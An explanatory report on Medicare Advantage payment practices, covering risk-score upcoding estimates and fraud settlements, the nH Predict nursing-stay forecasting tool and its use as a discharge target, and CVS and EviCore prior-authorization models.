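The $22 billion attributed to coding is much less than the $76 billion often quoted as the cost of upcoding. The larger figure is MedPAC's estimate of how much more Medicare will pay for private-plan members in 2026 than they would have cost in traditional Medicare. About $57 billion of it comes from favorable selection, which means that people who join private plans tend to need less care than their risk scores predict, even before a plan manages their care or codes their diagnoses. Without selection and coding, the plans would cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare, which brings the total to $76 billion. The $22 billion includes accurate codes that a doctor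 in traditional Medicare would have left out, so it is not an estimate of fraud.

Coding also varied widely around the average. In 2024, eight insurers had scores more than 20 percent above the level in traditional Medicare, while 16 percent of members were in plans that coded so little that the across-the-board reduction cost the plans money.

### The insurers' defence

Insurers argue that the formula calls for complete records and that MedPAC exaggerates the difference. The memo *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), written for the Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for the private plans, cites an analysis by CMS's leaders that puts the difference at only 1.5 to 2 percent. CMS also decided that the minimum reduction was "sufficient" for 2027. So CMS and MedPAC disagree by billions of dollars. The USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* describes the industry's criticism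 as an advocacy campaign to discredit MedPAC.

A weak point in MedPAC's method is its assumption that people of the same age, sex, Medicaid status and living situation are equally ill on average in both programs. The method attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding, so the estimate would be too high if private plans attracted sicker people within those groups. A study by Oseran and colleagues, which MedPAC cites, tested this with medical records and laboratory results and found no more obesity or chronic kidney disease in the private plans than in traditional Medicare, but more diabetes. Yet in the data plans submit for payment, Kronick and colleagues found obesity recorded 96 percent more often than in traditional Medicare, and moderate kidney disease 56 percent more often. Sicker members therefore do not seem to explain the extra diagnoses, at least for those two conditions.

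The defence is stronger on how plans spend the money. Rebates average $2,660 per member in 2026 and pay for benefits such as dental care, glasses and lower charges. A member may benefit when their plan records a forgotten illness, while taxpayers and people in traditional Medicare bear the cost. MedPAC has little data on how much members use the extra benefits.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026), the American Hospital Association complains that plans want "a sicker enrollee population" for their own risk scores and a healthier one when claims arrive. The association has its own interest in the dispute, and its $40 billion figure for insurers' coding in 2025 is an old MedPAC estimate that the commission has since cut to $28 billion.

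### What the government has alleged, settled and proved

All the cases below except the Massachusetts suit rest on the False Claims Act, which penalizes knowingly false claims for federal money. The state brought the Massachusetts suit over its own program. The settlements resolved allegations without a court deciding whether they were true.

Independent Health, an insurer in Buffalo, New York, owned DxID, a company that searched old records for missed diagnoses and took a share of the extra revenue. The Justice Department alleged that DxID coded conditions the records did not support and asked doctors to sign forms adding diagnoses to visits that had taken place long before. In a December 2024 settlement, Independent Health agreed to pay up to $98 million, with $34.5 million guaranteed, and DxID's chief executive agreed to pay $2 million.

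In January 2026, Kaiser Permanente affiliates agreed to pay $556 million, a record according to Becker's *Aetna to pay $118M to resolve Medicare Advantage upcoding allegations*. The government had alleged that Kaiser searched data on patients' histories for unreported diagnoses and pressed doctors to add them to the notes of past visits, sometimes more than a year later and sometimes for conditions that had not come up at the visit. The doctors who signed the additions had targets to meet, and the government alleged that bonuses depended on meeting them.

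In March 2026, Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million to settle two sets of allegations, according to the Justice Department's *Aetna Agrees to Pay $117.7 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. The first involved a one-sided review like the one in the table. For payment year 2015, Aetna allegedly paid coders to list every condition that members' charts supported, billed for the new ones, and kept the money for earlier codes that the coders had been unable to confirm. The second concerned morbid obesity codes from 2018 to 2023 for members whose recorded body mass index was inconsistent with the diagnosis. The department described human coders and no software. A short program could have checked the diagnosis codes against the recorded body mass index. If the allegation is right, Aetna either had no such check or did not act on the results.

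*United States v. UnitedHealth*, known as *Poehling*, led to a recommendation in the insurer's favor in March 2025. Benjamin Poehling, a former finance director at the company, sued in 2011, and the Justice Department took over the case in 2017. The department alleged that chart reviews brought UnitedHealth $7.2 billion from 2009 to 2016 and that Medicare would have paid $2.1 billion less if the company had removed unsupported codes, according to DistilINFO's *Medicare Fraud Case UnitedHealth Wins Ruling* (2025). Arnold & Porter's *End of an Era?* (2025) explains the legal theory that the company had failed to repay money. Doctors had submitted the codes, and UnitedHealth's coders later read the charts and came up with different ones.

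Suzanne Segal, the court-appointed special master, recommended judgment for UnitedHealth. In her *Report and Recommendation* (2025), she found that the government lacked any evidence for two essential elements of its claims. It had inferred that codes were wrong because the coders had not listed them, but had not used the medical records to show that they were. Without those records, she wrote, a jury "would be required to speculate" (quoted by S&P Global).

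Segal's conclusion concerns what was proved, and does not establish that the codes were right or that the company looked for mistakes in both directions. UnitedHealth still described the outcome as vindication after "more than a decade of DOJ's wasteful and expensive challenge", according to KFF Health News' *UnitedHealth Wins Ruling Over $2B in Alleged Medicare Advantage Overpayments*. A special master's recommendation is not binding until the judge adopts it. The Justice Department asked the court to reject it, according to Recamara's *US DOJ asks court to reject report*, and the two sides proposed a trial date of July 7, 2026 if the case survived.

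The government filed a similar suit over chart reviews, *United States v. Anthem*, against the insurer Anthem in 2020. The case was still undecided in July 2026, when the company filed an objection to two orders that had denied it information about what the government planned to present (Anthem, 2026).

*Massachusetts v. UnitedHealthcare*, filed in May 2026, concerns the state's Medicaid program for older people with low incomes, which pays plans at one of three levels according to an assessment in the member's home. In *AG Campbell Sues United Healthcare for Defrauding MassHealth Out of $100 Million* (2026), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office accuses the company of encouraging its nurses to record members as sicker than they were, including with depression or anxiety that nobody had diagnosed or treated. The office also alleges that internal reviews in 2018 and 2019 found many members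 at too high a level and that the company never repaid the difference. According to State AG Report's *Massachusetts AG Accuses UnitedHealthcare of Inflating Medicaid Reimbursements*, the complaint mentions copied-and-pasted assessments and fewer quality checks. GBH's *Mass sues insurance company over 100m in alleged MassHealth fraud* (2026) reported that UnitedHealthcare called the suit "meritless" and said the attorney general was wrong to think these members should not receive the support.

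Software plays a small part in these accusations. At Kaiser it helped to find candidates, and it doesn't appear in the Aetna and Massachusetts announcements. The alleged misconduct is what people did with a list of discrepancies.

### Audits, and a way to choose whom to audit

CMS can compare codes with charts, which the government did not do in Poehling, but for years it did little of this. Its audits of 2007 payments found average overpayments well above 10 percent at most of the contracts examined. It recovered only $13.7 million because it reclaimed money only for the members in its samples. It audited no payments for 2008, 2009 or 2010. A 2023 rule would have let CMS apply a sample's error rate to a whole contract. Humana sued, and in September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down because of how CMS had changed its reasons for one part of it. That part dealt with whether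 audits should allow for unsupported codes in traditional Medicare's own data, as insurers say any fair audit must. CMS has appealed. Meanwhile, it has announced audits of every eligible contract and selected 355 of them for payment year 2019, according to MedPAC.

Reading charts is slow, so it helps to know where to start. A plan with many diagnoses may be exaggerating or may have sick members. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, propose a way to tell the difference. They assume that a plan picks the rate of diagnosis *d* that maximizes

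R(d) − λ × c(d − d*)

where *d\** is the true rate among its members, *R* is the payment, *c* is the cost of exaggerating and λ is the plan's reluctance to game. A low λ means a plan that games readily. Nobody outside the plan knows *d\**, and Chang and colleagues prove that λ cannot be calculated without it.

The paper's example shows why choosing which plans to audit by their reported rates can fail. One plan has healthier members, with a true illness rate of 5 percent, and a λ of 10. Another has sicker members, with a true rate of 12 percent, and a λ of 30. If the payment equals the reported rate and the cost is λ times the square of the exaggeration, the first plan does best by reporting 10 percent and the second by reporting almost 14 percent. An auditor who went by reported rates would pick the second plan, which added less than two percentage points, and miss the first, which doubled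 its rate.

Chang and colleagues solve this by estimating what each plan would have reported about the other's members. They treat the plan like the drug in a clinical trial, and the diagnosis as the outcome. They train a model on members' characteristics and the codes each plan gave them, then use it to predict how the codes would change if the same people belonged to a different plan. A plan that would diagnose the same people more often has a lower λ. The method only ranks the plans, but an auditor with a limited budget needs little more than a ranking.

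They tested the method on 20 simulated plans whose λ they had set themselves. When the plans' members differed greatly in health, the best version found 86 percent of the five worst offenders within seven audits, compared with 52 percent for a standard program that looks for unusual records. Ranking plans by payment alone did worse than choosing at random. The method's advantage disappeared when members were similar in health.

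The test on real data is much weaker. Private insurers' claims are hard to obtain, so Chang and colleagues used data on 37,893 people in traditional Medicare and treated each state as if it were a plan. They ranked states by how readily doctors diagnosed uncomplicated diabetes and compared the ranking with 104 measures of each state's health care. The strongest positive correlation, 0.29, was with the share of outpatient therapy providers that were for-profit. Of the five strongest positive correlations, only that one met the usual threshold for statistical significance, and about five of 104 comparisons would meet it by chance. Doctors in traditional Medicare also gain little from a diabetes code, so they have little reason to game it.

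More fundamentally, the method treats every difference that remains after its adjustments as gaming. A plan whose doctors are better at detecting real diabetes would rank as an offender, an injustice insurers complain of. The method also assumes that members' other characteristics are truthfully reported. In Medicare Advantage, these would include earlier diagnoses, which the plan itself supplied and may have inflated. Chang and colleagues suggest running such rankings alongside existing audits, without acting on the rankings at first.

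### Changing the formula

CMS has had more success by changing what it pays for. Between 2024 and 2026 it phased in a new risk model, Version 28, which drops or limits diagnoses that plans recorded far more often than doctors in traditional Medicare did. CMS removed angina, a kind of chest pain, which the plans that coded most heavily had reported two and a half times as often as traditional Medicare. It kept diabetes but gave all three levels the same weight, so a complication no longer adds to the payment within the diabetes categories. Plans had been reporting fewer simple cases of diabetes than traditional Medicare and far more with complications.

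MedPAC calculates that in 2024 members' scores would have been about 18 percent above the comparable level under the old model and about 9 percent above it under the new one. The insurers that coded most heavily lost the most. The new model treats valid and doubtful angina codes alike, so a plan with many real cases loses too. The estimate comes from the first year of the change, when plans had had little time to learn which diagnoses now pay. MedPAC saw coding grow unusually fast after an earlier, similar revision.

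For 2027, CMS first proposed to go further by re-estimating the model from 2023 diagnoses and 2024 costs. With other technical changes, this would have cut payments by more than $15 billion, according to American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup*. Insurers objected that the proposal would hurt plans with the sickest members, and in April 2026 CMS kept the existing model. Patil and Schmidt report that the average increase in payments went from a proposed 0.09 percent to 2.48 percent, or 4.98 percent with the expected growth in risk scores. In a July letter from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote that the agency had "abandoned plans to curtail overpayments".

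CMS kept most of one proposal. Starting in 2027, diagnoses from "unlinked" chart reviews, which the plan has not tied to a particular visit, will no longer count toward the risk score. Plans submitted 88.8 million such records in 2023. When CMS tried to match them to visits by patient, provider and approximate date, it found no match for about 85 percent. Insurers replied that many of these diagnoses were valid and that technical problems had prevented the link, especially at smaller plans. CMS made an exception for members who switch insurers, because the new insurer may not have the old visit records.

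Chart reviews that a plan links to a visit still count, and the rule does not require plans to look for codes they should delete. One commenter warned CMS that plans could recover the excluded diagnoses by linking the unlinked records to visits. The agency answered that it had designed the rule to make sure each diagnosis was tied to a visit, not to lower risk scores by any particular amount.

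## 2015 to 2023: nH Predict, a forecast of nursing-home stays that became a target

Medicare Advantage plans can also save money by cutting back on stays in skilled nursing facilities. Some of these stays were longer than patients needed. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, write that nursing homes had for decades made money by keeping patients as long as possible. Tom Scully, who ran Medicare under President George W. Bush, built a business around this problem. He paid $6 million for a small firm with a forecasting algorithm and renamed it naviHealth. The company offered to manage plan members' care for the first 60 to 90 days after they left the hospital, in return for a share of any savings.

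By the summer of 2015, naviHealth was managing this care for more than two million people. Scully sold the company that year for $410 million. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, began using naviHealth for its plans in July 2019 and bought it in May 2020 for $2.5 billion. Humana and many regional insurers were customers too. In 2024 the company became Home & Community Care, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Its forecasting tool is called nH Predict.

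### What nH Predict takes in and puts out

A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist who works for naviHealth, enters the patient's main diagnosis, other illnesses, age, living situation and physical abilities. Ross and Herman describe a coordinator answering questions about a man in his 80s who had a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing. The questions included how much trouble he had eating with a spoon, whether he could read and understand a newspaper, and how much help he needed to get to the toilet.

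nH Predict compares the patient with similar people in a database of six million past patients and within minutes produces a six-page report. Allysia Druga, a naviHealth vice president, lists the contents in a sworn declaration filed with UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). They include how much function the patient may regain, how intensive the therapy should be, how long the stay will last and how likely a return to the hospital is. The report also covers the help the patient will need afterwards and where similar patients went when they left. For the man with the broken shoulder, the forecast was 17 days.

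Ross and Herman found that naviHealth had not disclosed exactly where nH Predict's data came from, which kinds of patients the database included, or how it grouped them by age, race, gender and income. A spokesperson said only that the database covered other Medicare Advantage members and included their location and "social vulnerability". The company could not cite any peer-reviewed study of the forecasts' accuracy.

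Patients suing UnitedHealth over denials have since obtained a court order for some of this information. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents on how the tool works and what its developers wanted it to achieve. The order exempts the tool's data, rules, source code and medical guidelines, so even the patients' lawyers may not learn exactly how nH Predict determines that two people are alike.

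### Why an average stay does not measure need

Medicare covers a stay in a nursing facility if, among other conditions, the patient needs skilled nursing or therapy every day and can in practice get it only there. The patient doesn't have to be improving, because care that prevents decline can also qualify. A forecast based on past stays estimates how long similar patients remained in a facility, not whether this patient meets Medicare's conditions.

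How long a patient stays in a nursing home depends on her recovery, but also on whether she has family to help, a home she can get around in and enough money. "Length of stay is not some biological variable," Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman. If a woman goes home early because she can't afford the copayment, the database records a short stay, and the tool may then forecast short stays for people like her.

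Averages would still be a poor guide even if everyone in the database had left at the right time. Suppose nH Predict finds ten past patients who resemble the 80-year-old woman with the broken hip. They stayed 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 16, 18, 22, 26 and 34 days, and each went home when she was ready. The mean is 17 days. If ten new patients need the same ten lengths of stay and their plan stops paying after day 17, six will already have gone home, and the plan will cut short the stays of the other four.

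| Days of care needed | Days covered | Days lost |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 17 | 1 |
| 22 | 17 | 5 |
| 26 | 17 | 9 |
| 34 | 17 | 17 |

The plan pays for 138 days instead of 170, a saving of 19 percent, and all the lost days come from the four patients who recover most slowly, although the forecast was exactly right for the group as a whole. If the shortened stays then entered the database, the mean for such patients would fall to 13.8 days, and the next forecast would be lower even though nobody had recovered faster. naviHealth has not disclosed whether nH Predict's database contains stays that earlier denials cut short.

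A forecast made on arrival also can't account for a later fall or infection. Coordinators can run the tool again, and did so when a patient moved from the hospital to the nursing facility, but the new forecast is also an average.

### Coverage that ended on day 17

In June 2019, nH Predict forecast that Frances Walter would need 16.6 days in a nursing facility. Walter was an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman who lived alone and had a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, which had hired naviHealth to manage such care, stopped paying on the 17th day. According to medical notes from that month, her pain was at the top of the scale, and she could not dress, use the bathroom or push a walker without help.

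Walter spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid while she fought the denial. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations later obtained a naviHealth report that appears to be hers. It forecasts a stay of 16.6 days, based on "similar patients", for someone admitted on June 3, 2019.

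The matching dates could be a coincidence, but Ross and Herman also obtained records of naviHealth's decision-making. Two days before the denial, one of its medical directors cited the 16.6-day forecast when asserting that Walter had recovered enough to no longer meet Medicare's criteria. This is the best evidence that a physician used the forecast to justify ending coverage. The case dates from before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth and involves another company's plan.

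Christine Huberty, a lawyer who helps older people in Wisconsin for free, told a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in May 2023 that she had repeatedly seen the same pattern. She said medical reviewers often referred to the predicted length of stay, but she discovered the reports only when she requested case files for hearings. One of her clients, 87-year-old Ken Drost, was recovering from hip surgery when Security Health Plan moved to end his coverage after 16 days, the length naviHealth had forecast. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* reports that he stayed another week at a cost of $2,624, and that the insurer agreed to pay just before his third appeal.

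A single instruction from a doctor could be a better guide to how long a patient needed to stay than the average. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. nH Predict forecast a stay of 15 days. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a couple of days after the forecast date, while staff were still moving her with a mechanical lift. An outside reviewer rejected her appeal, but a judge later ordered the insurer to pay for her whole stay, which had cost almost $40,000.

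Reporters and lawyers heard about these patients because they contested their denials, so the cases can't show how often coverage ended on the forecast date or how many of those decisions were wrong. Some patients also lost their challenges, including Judith Sullivan, aged 76. KFF Health News reported that she could walk only a few feet with help when UnitedHealthcare ended her coverage, and that a judge sided with the company.

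### A target of 3 percent, then 1 percent

Several former naviHealth employees told Ross and Herman that the tool had helped them understand patients' needs. But they objected to how managers used it after UnitedHealth took over, when the projected discharge date changed from a guide into a target.

Internal documents support their account. In 2022, naviHealth expected coordinators to keep patients' stays within 3 percent of the days nH Predict had projected. For 2023 it narrowed the margin to less than 1 percent, under the heading of ensuring "appropriate utilization". The target applied to a coordinator's patients as a group, so ten patients with a combined projection of 100 days could stay no more than 101 days in total. A staff presentation with monthly results showed that the coordinators it covered met the target early in 2023, but their patients' stays exceeded it by the summer.

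Former employees said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even if a patient's extra days met Medicare's rules. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals that included this one. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. naviHealth replied that the target was one of several measures, that missing it only led supervisors to look into the reasons, and that supervisors did not apply it to individual patients' care.

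The example above gives the company's reply some support. The forecasts for the ten patients total 170 days, and so do their actual needs. A coordinator could let every patient stay until ready and still meet the target, because the short stays would offset the long ones.

A coordinator has too few patients to rely on this. Ross and Herman describe one with 27. If 27 patients came at random from a population like the ten in the example, chance alone would put their total stay more than 1 percent over the forecast in more than four cases out of ten. The coordinator can't shorten the stays of patients who have already left, so the only way to get back under the limit is to move out those who are still there, who tend to be the ones who recover slowly.

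The 2023 target also included "short stays", in which patients soon returned to the hospital or chose to recover at home. This appears to mean that a patient's return to the hospital would have improved her coordinator's score. If she went back on day 3 of a projected 17, the coordinator would have had 14 spare days to use on other patients.

If naviHealth wanted coordinators to secure appropriate care, this target was a poor measure of that goal. The forecast could be accurate and useful for planning, but the target turned it into a proxy for need, limiting the total stay without setting a minimum to protect patients from leaving too soon. If managers mainly wanted to spend less, however, the target suited their purpose. Patrick Conway, who ran the UnitedHealth division that included naviHealth, reported with colleagues in 2022 that the company saved more than 20 percent per episode of care.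 Ross and Herman estimated UnitedHealth's savings at several hundred million dollars a year. The company declined to give a figure.

The savings alone don't prove that patients suffered. Conway argued that people would generally rather be at home, and a former coordinator who supported the tool said they face less risk of infection there. Managers' response to disagreement is more troubling. Employees who repeatedly asked for longer stays said their managers questioned whether they needed retraining. In 2021, staff complained in internal messages that physician reviewers had cut off coverage for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. One training document suggested that coordinators ask "Why would this patient be any different?" when a nurse argued that a patient could not leave safely. naviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence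 from nursing homes.

### UnitedHealth's account

In a February 2026 filing, UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a planning tool. A coordinator who knows roughly when a patient will go home can arrange home care, order safety equipment or help the family find somewhere more suitable to live. The tool also helps coordinators set dates for reviewing whether a patient still qualifies for coverage, though the company says each coordinator uses clinical judgment to make the final choice of date.

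About 1,500 coordinators review continuing stays, and another 460 clinicians handle requests for admission. Both groups can approve care, but if they can't establish that a patient qualifies, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors. Only the medical directors can deny care on medical grounds, and UnitedHealth says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient "without relying on nH Predict".

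That phrase comes from the company's lawyers. The paragraph they cite from Druga's sworn declaration is a little narrower. She states that naviHealth does not use the tool or its reports to deny care, and that only medical directors make such decisions, based on Medicare's criteria. She uses the present tense, so her statement doesn't contradict the records of Walter's case in 2019.

Druga also discloses that from 2019 until May 2023, clinicians ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred an admission request to a medical director. The filing maintains that the directors never relied on the tool to deny these requests, but it does not explain why staff produced a report at that point. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained a naviHealth presentation from January 2022 that describes a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement after the hospital.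 UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it meant the tool decided on admissions.

The 1 percent target applied to coordinators, regardless of what the medical directors read. UnitedHealth argued that the coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant to the lawsuit because coordinators can't deny care. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota disagreed and ordered the company to produce the measures, with records going back to November 2017. The court did not decide whether the tool makes coverage decisions. Coordinators can affect whether care is denied, because they can either approve more days themselves or refer the case to a medical director, who can deny it. A coordinator worried about meeting the target has a reason to refer.

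A careful medical director could correct for this by reading the whole record. But when employees complained in 2021 about one physician who kept overruling them, a supervisor said the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". naviHealth told Ross and Herman that it was unaware of the complaint and that it trained its physicians to read every document in a case.

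### How a review date could change the outcome

The forecast could affect patients even if UnitedHealth is right that its doctors ignore it, because it could determine when and how often a doctor considers ending a patient's coverage.

Suppose the doctor never sees a forecast, and each review of a patient who still qualifies has a one in ten chance of wrongly ending her coverage. If reviews take place on days 14 and 28, the patient in the example who needs 34 days has a 19 percent chance of losing coverage too soon. If the first review instead falls on the forecast date, day 17, and others follow every four days, she faces five reviews before she is ready to leave, and her risk rises to 41 percent even though the doctor is just as accurate. A patient who needs only 11 days goes home before the first review, so she faces no risk.

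Gloria Bent told the Senate hearing that a naviHealth coordinator gave her a discharge date of July 4, 2022 for her husband Gary, who had just had brain surgery, before the nursing facility had evaluated him. The company dropped that date but began issuing denials later in July. She won two appeals and lost the third, and the last two denials came four days apart. A former coordinator told Ross and Herman that her supervisor had instructed her to request new records as soon as a patient won an appeal, to restart the review process. naviHealth said a repeat denial might follow a change in circumstances, such as a new ramp at the patient's home, or a disagreement with the outside reviewer.

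Medicare requires periodic assessments, and a review near the expected discharge date may identify a patient who no longer needs daily skilled care. But naviHealth told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date projected, according to Ross and Herman. That instruction would make denials cluster around the forecast date even if no doctor saw the forecast.

The pattern Huberty noticed could therefore have arisen because doctors deferred to the forecast, as one apparently did in Walter's case, or because the forecast determined only when they examined the record. One way to find out would be to compare patients in the same condition whom doctors reviewed on the same day of their stay, say day 17, some with a forecast of 17 days and others with a forecast of 24. If doctors ended coverage more often for the first group, the forecast influenced their judgment;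 otherwise it affected only the timing of their reviews. naviHealth has the records needed for this comparison, but by 2023 it had published no study of how nH Predict performed in practice.

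## 2018 to 2023: approval models at UnitedHealthcare and CVS, and batch denials at Cigna

By 2019, large Medicare Advantage insurers were developing software to sort prior authorization requests for nursing facility stays. Most public information about this software comes from an October 2024 staff report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS Health, the owner of the insurer Aetna.

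The companies rejected the findings. CVS said that many of the documents were outdated and that others were drafts or internal papers that did not reflect its final decisions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*. Humana said the report, by the staff of Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal, was partisan. CVS has a point, because some of the models in the documents were never used. But employees wrote the documents for each other and included the companies' own estimates of what an approval or a denial was worth.

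### One CVS model at two settings

In 2019 CVS developed a model that predicted how likely its staff were to approve a request for inpatient care in a hospital, nursing facility or rehabilitation facility. The company trained the model on requests from 2017 and the first nine months of 2018, then tested it on requests from October 2018 through April 2019. The model could automatically approve requests but not deny them. Any request it did not approve would go to staff.

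CVS ran the test requests through the model at two settings. At "Maximize savings", the model approved a request only if the expected saving in staff time was greater than the expected medical cost of a mistake, by which CVS meant automatically approving a request that its personnel thought the company should have denied. At "Maximize auto-approvals", the model approved more requests, apparently up to the point where total losses would equal total savings.

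| Setting | "Mistake" approvals | Net result for Medicare Advantage requests |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize savings | 1.5% | Gain of about $3.6 million |
| Maximize auto-approvals | 2.1% | Loss of more than $400,000 |

The test covered nearly half a million requests, so a difference of 0.6 percentage points meant about 3,000 more approvals of requests that staff would have refused. CVS estimated their medical cost at more than $8 million. Since the net results differ by only about $4 million, the auto-approval setting must also have saved roughly $4 million more in staff time.

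These figures imply an objective like this:

net savings = *s* × *A* − *c* × *M*

where *A* is the number of automatic approvals, *s* is the staff cost saved on each, *M* is the number of mistaken approvals and *c* is the average cost of the care they allowed. For a single request that staff would approve with probability *p*, automatic approval pays only if *s* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*.

That condition is very strict when care is expensive and review is cheap. In October 2022, CVS estimated that automating up to 174,000 approvals of inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or about $76 each, and that 225,000 denials had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,100 each. At those values, a model should approve a request only if there is more than a 99.3 percent chance that staff would approve it. The 2019 test implies a loss of about $2,700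 per mistaken approval, which would lower the cutoff to about 97 percent.

### What the calculation left out

This objective does not penalize wrongful denials. CVS trained the model on its own past decisions and then scored it by whether it agreed with later ones. If reviewers had been wrongly refusing nursing care to a certain kind of patient, CVS would count it as a mistake when the model approved such a patient, but not when it left the case to the reviewers, who would refuse the care again.

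The missing cost can be added as a third term:

net savings = *s* × *A* − *c* × *M* − *h* × *W*

Here *W* is the number of patients wrongly denied and *h* is the harm from each wrongful denial, including care that the patient pays for or goes without. The model approves about 3,000 requests at one setting that staff deny at the other. Suppose one in five of these requests, or 600, met Medicare's criteria. Wrongful denials that happen at both settings cancel out, so only these 600 affect the comparison.

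| Cost of each wrongful denial | Maximize savings | Maximize auto-approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as in CVS's test | $3.6 million gain | $0.4 million loss |
| $5,000 | $0.6 million gain | $0.4 million loss |
| $10,000 | $2.4 million loss | $0.4 million loss |

The auto-approval setting is better if a wrongful denial costs more than about $6,700. This threshold depends heavily on the invented assumption that one in five of the 3,000 patients qualified for care. If only 100 had qualified, the threshold would rise to $40,000, and if none had, the savings setting would be better for Medicare as well as for CVS. To find the true share, doctors would have to reread the requests that staff had denied. CVS's test could not measure that share because CVS treated the staff's decisions as correct.

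CVS next found that, at the savings setting, the mistake rate was 0.5 percent for hospital admissions and 5.2 percent for post-acute care, meaning care after a hospital stay. Some difference was likely, because CVS denied post-acute requests often (18.8 percent of those for skilled nursing facilities in 2019), which left more denials for a model to miss. A later presentation suggested automatically approving 12.2 percent of Medicare Advantage requests overall but only 2 percent of those for post-acute care, so almost everyone who needed a nursing or rehabilitation facility would still have had to wait for a person to review the request.

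The test did not lead to any denials of care. CVS told the subcommittee that during the years the investigation covered, which ended in 2022, it used these models only to gather and analyze data. The model went live in May 2023, only for skilled nursing facilities. CVS also said it had kept trying to approve more cases automatically.

### How an approval cutoff can raise denials

The cutoff in an approve-only model determines how many requests reach a person who can deny them. The clearest account of this is about EviCore, a Cigna subsidiary that reviews requests for more than 100 insurers. In a typical year, CVS sends EviCore more than 60 percent of its prior authorization requests, mostly for specialized services.

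Former employees told ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, a news service, that some insiders called EviCore's algorithm "the dial". It scores each request by its chance of approval. EviCore can increase denials by sending its nurses and doctors every request that scores below 95 percent, instead of only those below 75 percent.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests that the algorithm scores accurately, 600 have a chance of approval above 95 percent, 300 average 85 percent, and 100 average 50 percent. With the lower cutoff, doctors review only the last 100 and deny 50. With the higher cutoff, they review 400 and deny 95. The denial rate rises from 5 to 9.5 percent, although the doctors apply the same standards and the software does not deny any requests.

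Some of the additional denials would be correct, because closer review should also catch more unnecessary care. But the reported reasons for moving the cutoff had nothing to do with whether requests had become more or less sound. Several former employees said EviCore raised it when the company had not saved its clients enough to justify their contracts, sometimes without the clients' knowledge. When doctors or employers complained about rejections, insurers could ask EviCore to lower it.

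Under some contracts, EviCore also took on responsibility for paying claims and kept all or part of the savings if they came to less than an agreed amount. Most of the people who described these practices were anonymous. Cigna replied that EviCore used algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and that the teams who developed them worked separately from the reviewers. Both statements could be true even if EviCore adjusted its algorithm to send more requests to reviewers.

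Denial rates can also miss part of the effect of reviews, because they don't count requests that doctors never make. In Vermont's Medicaid program, requests for heart scans fell by 38 percent in just over a year while EviCore was reviewing them. An EviCore executive called such a fall the "sentinel effect", in which doctors make fewer inappropriate requests because they know someone is checking. Doctors said they also gave up on legitimate requests.

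In late 2021 EviCore twice refused a heart catheterization for Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old Ohio welder who was short of breath. His doctor gave up on it and ordered a cheaper stress test, which EviCore approved. Cupp died of cardiac arrest the day after the test. ProPublica consulted four heart specialists. Three thought the catheterization was appropriate, and one would have started with the stress test. Nobody has shown that the dial's setting affected Cupp's case.

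### Why CVS kept reviewing requests

CVS's records show a more direct, financial reason to keep sending requests to reviewers. According to a May 2019 presentation, the company avoided more than $660 million in inpatient costs for its Medicare Advantage members in 2018. Other documents indicate that most such savings came from denied admissions. In March 2022, CVS postponed a plan to require prior authorization less often, because the lost savings would be "too large to move forward".

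Between 2019 and 2022, the number of post-acute requests that CVS subjected to prior authorization grew by 57.5 percent, while its membership grew by about 40 percent. The denial rate for skilled nursing facilities hardly changed, from 18.8 to 19.7 percent, but denials rose from about 22,000 to about 37,000 a year because there were more requests.

Emails from January 2022 suggest how CVS judged whether referring a case to a doctor was worthwhile. A senior employee listed the referral rate among the year's goals. The employee's manager replied that the aim was to reduce "unnecessary" referrals, and implied that the doctors' denial rate would indicate success. If doctors approve nearly every case they see, staff could probably have approved those cases without them, so the measure makes some sense. But doctors can also raise the denial rate by refusing more patients, and the subcommittee warned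 that the arrangement could add to the pressure on them to do so.

Reviewers could also see the recommendations of CVS's automated tools in a patient's file. CVS said it did not direct reviewers to read the recommendations or base decisions on them.

CVS openly intended one program, Post-Acute Analytics, to reduce spending on care. The program, from an outside vendor, used artificial intelligence and electronic records to monitor patients in skilled nursing facilities in real time. In April 2021, a CVS vice president told colleagues that they had about a week to find $19.5 million in savings for the Medicare business in 2022. Post-Acute Analytics offered the largest savings of the group's ideas.

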